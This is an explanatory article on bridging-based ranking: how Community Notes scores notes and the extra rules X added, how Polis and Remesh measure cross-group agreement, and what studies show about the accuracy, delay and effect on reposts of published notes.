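If someone at −1 rates the note helpful, the model has to lower the note's factor and raise its intercept to fit the rating, because a large positive factor would predict that this person dislikes the note. One such rater raises the intercept from 0.10 to 0.34, and a second raises it past the cutoff.

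A note like the one in the last row would have passed the pilot's 84% rule, but here its intercept is far below the cutoff. By contrast, ten people split equally between the two ends can get a note shown if they all find it helpful.

### A count threshold inside the penalty

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. To see how, subtract from each rating everything that the global mean, the rater's leniency and viewpoint can explain. Call what remains the viewpoint-adjusted rating. With the other values held fixed, Goyal and colleagues show that the note intercept is:

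note intercept = sum of the viewpoint-adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + penalty weight)

The score is an ordinary average, except that the penalty weight acts like a few extra ratings of zero, which matter less as real ratings accumulate. If every viewpoint-adjusted rating is 0.6 and the penalty weight is 3, five ratings give a score of 3/8, or 0.375, and X doesn't show the note. Ten ratings give 6/13, or about 0.46, and X shows it.

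There is no single minimum, because the number of ratings required depends on how favourable they are.

| Average viewpoint-adjusted rating | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 12 |
| 0.45 | 24 |
| 0.40 | Never enough |

This resembles the lower confidence bound, but the penalty is cruder because it doesn't account for how much the raters disagree, and its weight isn't based on a chosen error rate.

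The size of the effect in the real system is less clear. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings. They report that X's code adds up the squared errors and applies a fixed intercept penalty of 0.15. At that weight, five viewpoint-adjusted ratings of 0.6 would give an intercept of 0.58, and a single such rating would give 0.52. The penalty alone would then hold back few notes, and other rules would have to do most of the filtering.

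X's own Community Notes team reports that, in practice, notes in June 2026 generally needed at least 10 ratings to become Helpful but only 5 to become Not Helpful (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Of the notes still at Needs More Ratings, 54% had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had effectively no chance of appearing, whatever their raters thought.

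The penalty may partly explain the difference between 10 and 5. It pulls every score towards zero, and −0.08 is much closer to zero than 0.40. In the simplified example, one unhelpful rating would already take a note to −0.10, so the explicit minimum of five ratings delays the Not Helpful label.

Some AI-written notes are deleted before they reach ten ratings. The Community Writer, an AI program run by X's parent company, writes 41% of all proposed notes, and a separate model checks the ratings on those notes every minute. If a note looks very unlikely to succeed, the model can delete it after three or four ratings, far fewer than X requires for a note to succeed. Miller and colleagues introduced this rule to save volunteers' time.

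### Whose ratings count

A breadth threshold also depends on who gets counted. In the 2022 design, the program first removed notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had made fewer than ten ratings. The median note had only four ratings, so this left 7,088 of the 15,368 notes written in the first 45 weeks.

The program then fitted the model twice. After the first fit, it gave each note a provisional label and kept only the raters whose early ratings matched those labels at least 66% of the time. A rating counted as early if it was among a note's first five and came within the first 48 hours, so that nobody could earn a good record by copying a label that was already public. Raters who also wrote notes needed at least five helpful notes for every unhelpful one. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings, and the second fit produced the final scores.

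The filters are meant to exclude careless and hostile raters, but they are somewhat circular. A person who often disagrees with the provisional result can't influence the final one, so the second fit measures agreement among people who have already tended to agree. This is less of a problem than it would be under majority rule, because a rater's record only includes notes that received a clear label in the first fit. Even so, the filters might exclude a thoughtful person with unusual standards, and they can keep a committed partisan who recognises the notes that both sides like. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X still filters raters by their record.

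After filtering, every remaining rater has equal weight in the formula for the note intercept. Goyal and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose past ratings were more informative.

### Rules that X has added

The model still determines the outcome in most cases, but X has added other conditions. A note needs at least five ratings before X considers it. Its factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, so a strongly partisan note can't become Helpful even if its intercept is high. Helpful ratings must also outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin.

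Since March 2025, X has delayed every note that reaches the cutoff by at least 30 minutes, during which contributors can preview and rate it. A separate model flags notes that are likely to lose their Helpful status and can hold them for up to 180 minutes. It uses how widely the supporters' factors are spread and how many ratings of each kind came from raters with factors above 0.3, below −0.3 and in between. Two weeks later, X added a measure of whether the ratings arrived in a burst. If the note still meets the standard when the delay ends, X shows it.

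This wait works like a minimum number of ratings, though it is set in minutes. Half an hour may bring dozens of extra ratings on a popular post and none on an obscure one. The wait may partly explain why the observed minimum is closer to ten ratings than five, though Miller and colleagues don't give a cause.

Raters can also tick reasons for their judgment, such as "incorrect". According to X's ranking guide (2025), a note must reach a higher score if raters who were unlikely to call it incorrect, based on the model's predictions, do so surprisingly often. An objection from likely supporters therefore counts for more than one from likely opponents.

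Two other rules count people on each side of the axis directly. One addresses the risk that volunteer raters may have come from a campaign. To make manipulation harder, X invites randomly selected contributors, whom an organised group can't choose, to rate some notes, and compares their score with everyone's score. The check applies when the random raters' score is significantly lower for a note that would otherwise be rated Helpful. The random group must have at least eight raters, with at least two from each side, though eight people are too few to measure opinion precisely.

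The strictest rule applies to notes about an image or video. X can attach such a note automatically to every post that contains the same media, sometimes thousands of posts, so a mistake would spread much further than one in a note on a single post. The note needs at least five raters from each side, and at least 80% of the raters on each side must agree that it is helpful. The rule combines thresholds for count, diversity and agreement, and anyone who knows the raters' sides can check it without a statistical model.

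X has also been loosening some conditions. It has tested previews of notes that have strong support from different perspectives but few ratings so far, and a new scoring method, the Gaussian Model, that it hopes will show many more helpful notes. Andreou and Sirivianos list a Gaussian component as part of the deployed system, along with separate models for particular topics and groups of raters.

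Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the 2022 formula still describes how notes are chosen, after so many additions, by comparing their own note intercepts with X's actual decisions. They measured separation on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The intercept separated Helpful notes from Not Helpful ones almost perfectly, at 0.993, while the factor did no better than chance. When they compared Helpful notes with all other notes, including undecided ones, the intercept scored 0.880. So the intercept still accounts for most of the separation between notes, but it doesn't fully determine which promising notes X shows.

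### Does a note need support from both sides?

People often say that a note needs support from both sides. According to X's help page, "enough contributors from different points of view" must rate it as helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos go further, writing that the threshold ensures high predicted ratings from raters in both camps (on both sides of zero).

That usually happens, but the core model doesn't require it. The model estimates how much of a note's support can be explained by raters' viewpoints, without counting the raters on each side. A high intercept means that viewpoint leaves much of the support unexplained.

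In the simplified example, a note can score well even if nobody from either end has rated it. Suppose ten raters all have a factor of exactly zero and all find a note helpful. The note factor doesn't affect their predicted ratings, so all their support goes into the intercept, which reaches 0.46. That is the same score the note would get from five raters at each end.

A note can also pass when all of its raters are on one side. Suppose ten people at +0.2 and ten at +1 find it helpful. If the note's appeal were purely partisan, the people at +0.2 should have liked it much less than the people at +1. Both groups liked it equally, so the model gives the note an intercept of 0.42 and a factor of only 0.20. In effect, the model extrapolates to people on the negative side, even though none of them rated the note. The extra rules might still stop this note from passing, especially if X asks randomly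 selected raters about it.

Some real raters have factors near zero. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps a new rater's factor close to zero until there are enough ratings to estimate it. The model therefore treats a committed partisan with a short history as neutral, and neutral raters have the most influence on the note intercept. Requiring at least ten ratings per rater limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

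The core model also doesn't require equal approval from both ends. Suppose 100 people rate a note, 50 at +1 and 50 at −1. If all 50 at +1 find it helpful, the note reaches the cutoff when at least 32 of the 50 at −1 do too. With exactly 32, the same note would fail the rule for images and video, because 64% is below that rule's 80% minimum.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes the requirement more accurately. A note needs positive ratings from a sufficiently diverse set of users, and their partisan tendencies must not predict the ratings. The diversity required depends on the ratings themselves, as the examples show.

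Inferring breadth has advantages over requiring a minimum number of raters from each side. People choose which notes to rate, and one side may have little interest in a post. A strict minimum would leave a note on that post waiting, and a small group could block it by not rating it, as the Southern rater could in the car-ban example. The model can also use ratings from moderates, whom a two-sided rule has to assign to one side or ignore. But an inference can be wrong in ways that a headcount can't. The score may misrepresent how broad the support is if the raters' estimated positions are inaccurate, or if raters disagree about something that a left–right axis doesn't capture.

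A December 2021 survey by Wojcik and colleagues offers one test of the inference, because it asked Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors about 38 notes. Democrats rated the model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the notes simpler methods chose, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. If the vote-counting rule had been favouring one side, we would hope to see a larger gain on the other. However, the researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the chosen model's results may have been partly luck.

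Another survey, in April 2022, evaluated the chosen algorithm. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes it selected somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The notes appealed to many people in both parties, but a rule that required a clear majority in each party might have rejected some of them.

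## What other ways are there to measure agreement across groups?

Requiring a majority in each party means first identifying each person's party. Community Notes avoids this because, as Wojcik and colleagues point out, its continuous scale needs no separate groups. Other systems sort people into groups and compare how much each group approves of an item. Their formulas are short enough to check by hand, but the scores depend heavily on who draws the groups and how.

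All of these systems use bridging-based ranking. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, apply the term to methods that reward content for increasing understanding and trust across divides. Most social media feeds instead rank posts by expected engagement, such as clicks, comments and shares, so a post that enrages half its readers can rank high. In Ovadya and Thorburn's simplest example of bridging, the top post is one that both parties like and the bottom post is the most divisive. This version, which they call "diverse approval", is the most common, probably because approval is much easier to record than understanding or trust.

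Diverse approval seems to be related to quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those with a one-sided audience. The signs of quality included more respectful language and less engagement with bullying.

A designer turns a ranking into a breadth threshold by setting a minimum score or showing only the top few items. The score then combines a diversity threshold with an agreement threshold.

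### Polis and Remesh

Polis, an online platform for public consultations, informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-hailing. Participants post short comments and vote on each other's, and the software groups people by their votes. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The software excludes people who have cast fewer than seven votes and fills in each missing vote with the comment's average. It then uses principal component analysis to place the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering method divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

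A comment's score is its approval rate in each group, multiplied together:

Polis score = a₁ × a₂ × … × aᵣ

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that approves, and r is the number of groups. If 80% of each of two groups approve, the score is 0.64. If 95% of one group and 10% of the other approve, it is about 0.10, so strong disapproval from one group is enough to give a comment a low score. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. With 80% approval in each of five groups, the score is only 0.33, so a fixed minimum score would be much stricter in a conversation with five groups than in one with two.

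Before calculating each rate, Polis adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval to the group's votes. A group where three out of three people approve therefore counts as 4/5, or 80%, and one where 30 out of 30 approve counts as 31/32, or 97%. Like the intercept penalty in Community Notes, this makes it harder for comments with few votes to score highly. But a group that hasn't voted counts as 50%, so the formula rewards support across groups without strictly requiring it. A comment with 97% in one group and no votes in the other would score 0.48, ahead of a comment that 65% of both groups support (0.42).

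Remesh is a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding, including during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Participants answer a question in their own words and vote on a sample of other people's answers, and a statistical model predicts the votes they didn't cast. The organisers usually name the groups in advance, by nationality for example. The score is the lowest approval rate in any group:

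Remesh score = the smallest of a₁, a₂, …, aᵣ

A score of 0.70 means that at least 70% of every group approves, however many groups there are. That makes it easy to set an agreement threshold and explain it to the public.

### Sixty approvals divided in different ways

The two formulas can rank the same items in opposite orders. Blair and colleagues give an example with 100 people, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and items that 60 people approve of.

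| Approvals in the group of 70 | Approvals in the group of 30 | Approval rates | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 86% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 36 | 24 | 51% and 80% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Remesh ranks the even split of 60% and 60% highest, because any other division of the 60 approvals lowers one group's approval rate. Polis ranks it below the last item, which is supported by everyone in the smaller group but less than half of the larger group. The Polis product is highest when the same number of people in each group approve (30 and 30), rather than the same share.

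Blair and colleagues trace this to two ideas of bridging. One is proportionality, where an item bridges best if every group approves it at the same rate. The other is connectivity, which is the number of pairs of approvers from different groups. The 60%–60% item has 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, and the last item has 30 × 30 = 900.

Connectivity makes sense for an organiser who wants to unite people from different groups around something they share. It is a poor basis for a decision that binds everybody, because only 43% of the larger group supports the winning item in this example. If a rule required a majority in each group, the 60%–60% item would pass and the Polis favourite would fail.

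A weakness of the minimum is that it ignores every group except the least favourable one. An item with 60% support in both groups gets the same score as an item with 60% in one and 100% in the other, even though the second has more support overall and no less in either group.

### Naming the groups

In 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used Remesh with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). Their partner, the Alliance for Middle East Peace (a network of civil-society groups), planned to pass any joint demands on to governments.

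The organisers divided participants into three groups instead of the more obvious two, Israelis and Palestinians. The three were Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not fully identify with either of the others. This mattered because the minimum rule lets every named group hold back a statement, however few members it has, but doesn't let a minority within a group do so. The organisers wanted each side to have equal influence without turning people away to balance the numbers.

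Each group first held its own dialogue to build some trust, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one. The organisers kept the statements whose predicted approval was above a cutoff in every group. But they saw that if they divided people further by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridged the main conflict could fail because the model predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup disliked it. So they made a second list with the Community Notes method, which doesn't need demographic groups, and combined the two lists.

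The problem gets worse quickly as groups multiply, even if every vote is real. Suppose 80% of each group approves of a statement, ten randomly chosen people from each group vote, and the rule requires more than 60% approval in every group. The chance that the statement fails because of an unlucky sample is 23% with two groups and 72% with ten. A designer who adds groups therefore needs more raters in each one or a lower agreement threshold.

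A language model condensed the surviving statements, and reviewers from different sides checked the wording. All participants then voted on the final versions, so the published results contain no predicted votes. Five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, each won at least 90% approval in every group. Five messages to residents of the region each won at least 84%. The least popular of these messages was a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

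These numbers are remarkable for the middle of a war. But a diversity threshold can only ensure variety among the people who take part, and here they were peacebuilders who had volunteered. As Konya and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show what Israelis and Palestinians in general think.

Konya and colleagues also warn that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so bridging may favour statements too empty to act on. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested a version of this worry. They measured a statement's ambiguity by asking judges whether it permitted or prohibited particular cases. A statement scored 0 if the judges agreed on every case and 1 if they were evenly divided on all of them. In two large public discussions, the more ambiguous statements did not win broader support.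 Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

That is somewhat reassuring, though the judges were language models playing different stakeholders. A statement can also be unambiguous but bland. For example, everyone may know exactly what "condemn violence" means and still learn nothing from its universal support.

### One division or many

Both formulas start from a single division of people into groups. Blair and colleagues object that this can miss other important disagreements. People who split along national lines on one question may split by age or income on the next, so an item with support across the first divide may lack it across the second.

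Dividing voters into groups in only one way can also give strange results. In 2007, researchers asked French voters which of the 12 presidential candidates they approved of. Of the 2,836 voters in the dataset, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, but the Polis formula ranked him 11th for bridging. It put Arlette Laguiller first, although her supporters were fewer and more alike in their other votes. The clusters the software found happened to be unfavourable to Bayrou.

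Small changes in the clustering can greatly change a comment's score. Blair and colleagues reproduced Polis's scores exactly for a conversation with 371 comments when they used Polis's own groups. When they ran a very similar clustering method instead, the overall ranking stayed close to the original, but at least one comment's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their alternative uses every comment to divide people into two groups. To score comment X, the program takes another comment, Y, and separates the people who approve of Y from those who don't. It calculates how well X does in each group, repeats this for all the other comments, and averages the results.

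For example, suppose four of six people approve of X and two approve of Y, with one approving of both. X has the support of one of Y's two approvers (50%) and three of the four people who disapprove of Y (75%). X scores 0.50 on this division if the designer uses the lower rate, or 0.375 if the designer multiplies the two rates.

Blair and colleagues prove that a score must have this averaged form if it meets three conditions. It must treat all voters alike, stay the same if every voter is duplicated, and, when two sets of comments are combined, equal the weighted average of the two sets' scores. The last condition is the most debatable, because it gives every comment equal weight. If people post thirty comments about parking and two about housing, the parking dispute will dominate the score. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments, but then someone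 has to decide which comments those are.

A designer still has to choose how to score each division, and they propose one formula for connectivity and another for proportionality. The connectivity formula is pairwise disagreement:

pairwise disagreement = 4 × (approvers in group 1 / everyone) × (approvers in group 2 / everyone)

Averaged over all the divisions, this is proportional to the total disagreement among pairs of the item's approvers. Two people's disagreement is the share of comments on which their votes differ. In the example with 100 people, the 30–30 item scores 4 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.36 and the 42–18 item scores 0.30, so they rank in the same order as on Polis. Unlike the Polis score, pairwise disagreement doesn't depend on which group the disapprovers belong to. If the 30 and 30 approvers came from two groups of 50, the Polis score would fall from 0.43 to 0.36, while pairwise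 disagreement would stay at 0.36.

The proportionality formula is the p-mean, an average with an adjustable penalty for uneven support:

p-mean = (w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p)

Here w is the first group's share of the population. When p is 1, the formula gives the overall approval rate, regardless of how approval is distributed between the groups. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest rate, as on Remesh. At p = 0, where the formula above would divide by zero, the score is a₁^w × a₂^(1−w).

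| Item | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 43% and 100% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

A designer can therefore penalise uneven support without basing the score entirely on the least favourable group. At p = −1, for instance, more approval from the more favourable group still raises the score a little.

The choice of formula affects which results the organisers of a consultation see. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, three formulas favoured different comments, and a city council would probably draw a different lesson from each. The top comment under the Polis formula predicted that customers would have to pay more. When the lowest rate was averaged over many divisions, the top comment was that no business should pay less than a livable wage. Pairwise disagreement favoured a comment calling the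 policy a good but imperfect start, which had the highest overall approval of the three, at 72%.

### When most of the votes are missing

Participants in a busy consultation rarely read every comment, so a score that needs nearly complete votes is of little use. In the Seattle conversation, 339 people cast about 16% of the possible votes on 54 comments, and the median for a public collection of Polis conversations is 15.5%.

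Blair and colleagues tested how missing votes affect these rankings, using French election data from 2002 and 2007 that include every voter's opinion of every candidate. They hid some of the votes, recalculated each ranking, and compared it with the same formula's ranking on the full data. When they hid votes at random, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean gave rankings close to the originals. The Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate when fewer than half of the votes remained.

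Polis doesn't choose at random which comments people see, so the simulations also included its selection method. With few votes visible, the Polis ranking was then negatively correlated with the full-data ranking, so candidates who belonged near the top tended to appear near the bottom. This is probably because the Polis ranking depends on a single clustering step, which becomes unreliable when most of the votes are guesses. Averaging over many divisions of the voters limits the effect of any one bad division.

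This is good evidence that the new scores are more stable, but it doesn't show that they identify the right items. Each formula was compared with its own results, so a formula that always ranked candidates alphabetically would have gotten a perfect score. The gap was also smaller on three datasets with fewer than 100 voters each.

The mathematical guarantee for the new scores is much weaker than the experimental results. It shows that the scores become accurate as more people take part, and that the number of people required grows slowly with the number of comments. But the formula covers the worst case. For 54 comments and 15% of the votes, it requires well over a billion participants to guarantee with 95% confidence that a comment's pairwise-disagreement score is within 0.1 of the true value.

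### A second axis in Community Notes

The same objection applies to the single axis in Community Notes. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough by giving every rater and note a second factor. They held back 2% of the ratings and checked how well each version of the model predicted them.

| Number of axes | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
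| 3 | 0.289 |

Adding a second axis improved predictions about a quarter as much as adding the first, and adding a third improved them hardly at all. When the ratings were shuffled among the raters and notes, a model with two axes predicted no better than one with none, so the improvement on the real data doesn't come merely from having more numbers to adjust.

They also estimated raters' positions from notes on eight topics and used those positions to predict ratings of notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first. They interpret the second axis in their main model as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it. This interpretation is a guess based on the topics, since nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. Part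 of the axis may reflect region or language instead.

Notes that divide raters on the second axis are published much less often. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of the fifth that were least divisive on the second axis, compared with 11.7% of the most divisive fifth.

The notes that X rejects even though they bridge the political divide also have low intercepts in the two-axis model, so X wouldn't publish them if it added an axis but kept its current rule. It would have to decide which divides a note must bridge. The system would be stricter if it required support across both divides and looser if it accepted support across either. For a note about vaccines, a reader might reasonably care more about agreement between people who trust health agencies and people who don't than about agreement between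 left and right.

### Topics that divide everyone

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple bridging score brought higher-quality websites to the top, but it could also push down pages about controversial topics.

This can happen without any bad articles. Suppose an article on pruning roses has 75% approval on the left and 70% on the right, while a careful explainer on immigration has 55% and 45%. Even if the explainer is the best article on immigration, every well-liked gardening article will rank above it. A ten-item feed could easily end up with no politics.

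Milli and colleagues suggest accounting for topic. The platform could compare immigration articles only with each other, which would put the explainer ahead of an attack piece that 80% of the left and 5% of the right approve of. The designer then has to decide what counts as a topic and how much space to give each one.

This solution suits a feed, which has to show something. It is harder to justify for deciding whether to attach a correction to someone's post, because the platform would require less agreement on the subjects where people disagree most. Community Notes does publish a much smaller share of notes on divisive subjects. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, 27% of notes about scams and fraud became Helpful, compared with 7% of notes about immigration. Some of that gap may come from differences in the notes themselves.

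### People whom no top comment represents

Many people may be left out even when every selected item has support from all the groups. Suppose a news site has 100 readers, half on the left and half on the right, and room to highlight five comments. The five with the highest bridging scores might all appeal to the same 60 moderates, 30 from each side. The other 40 readers would agree with none of the highlighted comments.

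*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) proposes using justified representation, a guarantee from the theory of electing committees. If n people share k places, a group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve one. If all members of such a group approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of something in the final selection. With 100 readers and five places, the minimum group size is 20. If 25 of the 40 unhappy readers all like the same comment, the moderates' selection violates the guarantee, and the site could fix this by replacing one of the five comments with that one.

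The guarantee doesn't require anyone to name the groups in advance, because any set of people who like the same comment can qualify. It also works with any ranking score, since the site chooses the highest-scoring selection it can find that meets the guarantee.

Revel and colleagues tried this on Remesh data from 2024, in which Americans answered ten questions about campus protests. For each question they selected eight comments. When they ranked comments by approval across left, centre and right, an average of 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. Adding the guarantee reduced this share to 4%. When they ranked comments by total approvals, the guarantee reduced it from 18% to 5%.

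The diverse-approval selections already satisfied the guarantee on half of the questions, and enforcing it lowered the diverse-approval score only slightly. On the first question, the selection without the guarantee scored about 5% higher. On the second, the best selection already met the guarantee, but the approximate method still lowered the score by about 2%. However, the results rely partly on predicted votes, and nobody has tested how real readers respond to these rankings.

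The guarantee is fairly weak, since one satisfied person is enough to cover a whole group. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that two very popular comments might satisfy it on their own in a selection of seven, leaving the other five places unconstrained. A stricter version assigns every participant to one of the selected comments, with equal numbers for each, so a couple of popular comments can't satisfy it alone. Hafid and colleagues compared several selection rules on Remesh data, and none was best on every measure. A bridging rule favours comments that all sides accept, while a representation rule can include comments that some people strongly dislike.

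Representation guarantees apply to selections of several items, such as a page of comments or a set of principles. They don't help decide whether to show one note or use one label. When only one item is selected, the guarantee entitles a group to representation only if the group includes everybody, so it rules out almost nothing. A designer who must accept or reject items one at a time still needs an agreement threshold and has to decide which groups must meet it.

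## What have these thresholds achieved and cost on social media?

Community Notes has accepted and rejected notes in public since 2021, so researchers can study both those that pass its threshold and those that fail. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,614,743 notes from the first four years. X showed 8.3% of them, and 87.7% stayed undecided.

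The notes that appear seem mostly accurate, and they slow the spread of the posts they correct. But they tend to appear late, and notes on the most divisive subjects often don't appear at all.

### Accuracy and trust

The best-known figure on accuracy comes from Allen and colleagues, who examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in 2024. They judged 97% of them entirely accurate, as Miller and colleagues report. That is impressive for a contentious subject, but we can't tell from it how much the threshold contributed. If nearly all the hidden notes were accurate too, the threshold would be adding little accuracy while keeping many accurate notes from readers.

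There is less evidence about hidden notes. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 notes with the most votes on the 2024 US elections in *The trust-consensus paradox*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. They considered 11 of the notes accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of the 25. The threshold therefore held back at least nine notes that they judged met these criteria and at least twelve that they judged did not.

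They also checked the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings. More than three quarters were easy to understand and addressed the post's claim, but only 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources.

An experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues compared community notes with simple flags that call a post misleading. People across the political spectrum found the notes significantly more trustworthy, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong. This is good evidence for explaining corrections. It is much weaker evidence that people trust a note because a broad group approved it, since a professional fact-checker could write the same explanation.

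De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that some of this trust depends on notes avoiding controversy. If X lowered the threshold and more notes appeared on divisive posts, confidence in the programme might fall, though this is speculation.

### What a note does to a post

In a randomised trial by X, users who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it than a control group who saw no notes. Because the groups were random, the notes must have caused the difference. But the trial measured individual decisions. When one person doesn't repost something, their followers don't get the chance to repost it from them, so the effect on total reposts could be quite different.

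Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated the total effect without a randomised trial. They followed 40,074 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, and recorded their likes, reposts, replies and views every five minutes. X attached a note to 6,753 of these posts.

For each post with a note, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes had never passed. They chose the weights so that the average engagement matched the noted post's history up to the moment the note appeared. They then used the average after that moment to estimate the engagement the post would have had without the note.

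| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive after most reposts have happened. Without a note, the average post would have collected 2,230 reposts, roughly 556 of them after the time the note appeared. The note prevented 254 of those, or 45.7%. Even a note that stopped all further reposts would have cut the lifetime total by only 25%, so X would probably gain more from faster notes than from more persuasive ones.

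The notes also shortened the chains of reposts from one person to the next, compared with synthetic controls that grew by the same amount. The number of people reposting at the widest point was about the same.

This is strong evidence for an observational study. As a check, Slaughter and colleagues treated each note as if it had appeared an hour early, and they found no effect during that hour. However, raters didn't agree on a note for the comparison posts, so those posts may differ in ways that earlier engagement doesn't capture. If a news report persuaded raters to approve a note and other users to stop sharing the post, the analysis would attribute the resulting drop in sharing to the note.

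Other observational studies also found that notes reduce the spread of posts. Renault and colleagues found that reposts fell by nearly 50%, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly double the odds that the author deletes the post. Notes can also make conversations angrier. Another study reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appeared, with larger effects on political posts.

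### How late notes are

Estimates of the delay vary because researchers measure from different starting points. De la Fuente and colleagues measured from when the post was published and found a median of 15.6 hours. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the US think tank R Street, measured from when the note was written to its first verdict and found a median of about six hours. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average of 26 hours, which is higher partly because a few very slow notes raise an average more than a median.

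The studies cover different periods, so we can't subtract one figure from another. Still, the gap between six and 15.6 hours suggests that a good part of the delay comes before anyone has written a note to rate, and that the threshold causes only the rest.

Corrections can appear much faster as replies, which don't need approval. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two hours, while a note took about 24 hours on average. But replies can be wrong, and many readers never open them.

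Delay matters most in emergencies. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts containing false or harmful claims, with over 111 million views in total. Only five had a visible note, and the median wait was 46 hours. In a similar sample of 50 posts about the identity of the gunman who tried to assassinate Donald Trump that July, just over 20% received a note.

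### Too few raters, or too little agreement

Some notes should stay hidden, because contributors often write notes arguing that a post needs no note, and several notes may compete to correct the same post. The most annotated post in the data from Mohammadi and colleagues is Trump's police mugshot, captioned "Election Interference, Never Surrender!" None of its 90 notes appeared, but a photograph with a slogan may not need a correction.

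The share of posts that get a note is therefore a fairer measure of coverage than the share of notes that pass. Coverage is still low by this measure. When someone proposed notes for a post, one of them reached Helpful status in just 13.55% of cases.

A note can fail because too few people rated it or because the people who rated it disagreed. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes were short of raters, with fewer than ten ratings each, while the other 46% already had ten or more. Recruiting more volunteers, or sending existing ones to neglected notes, would help the first group much more than the second.

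Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI programs wrote about 22,500 notes that were undecided, which R Street divided by cause. Of these, 7,040 had too few ratings, and a filter for one-sided ratings was blocking the rest, about 69%. The two causes overlap, because a note can have dozens of ratings and still have too few raters from one side.

R Street projects that 6,193 of the 7,040 neglected notes would pass if enough people rated them. This is probably far too optimistic, because the projection uses each writer's success rate among only the notes that reached a verdict. That rate was 88.8% overall, but it excludes every note the filter blocked. If the filter blocked the same share of the neglected notes as it did of the others, only about 1,800 would pass.

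The Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026 shows how raters can fail to agree on a simple fact. The Associated Press's automated feed loaded about 24,000 new votes for one group of candidates, and a minute later loaded the votes for the group that included Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. A screenshot taken during that minute seemed to show Pratt with none of the new votes, but he had received 21,870 across the two updates, more than either main rival.

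In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made a false claim about the election. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 appeared on the posts. A dashboard that distinguishes neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

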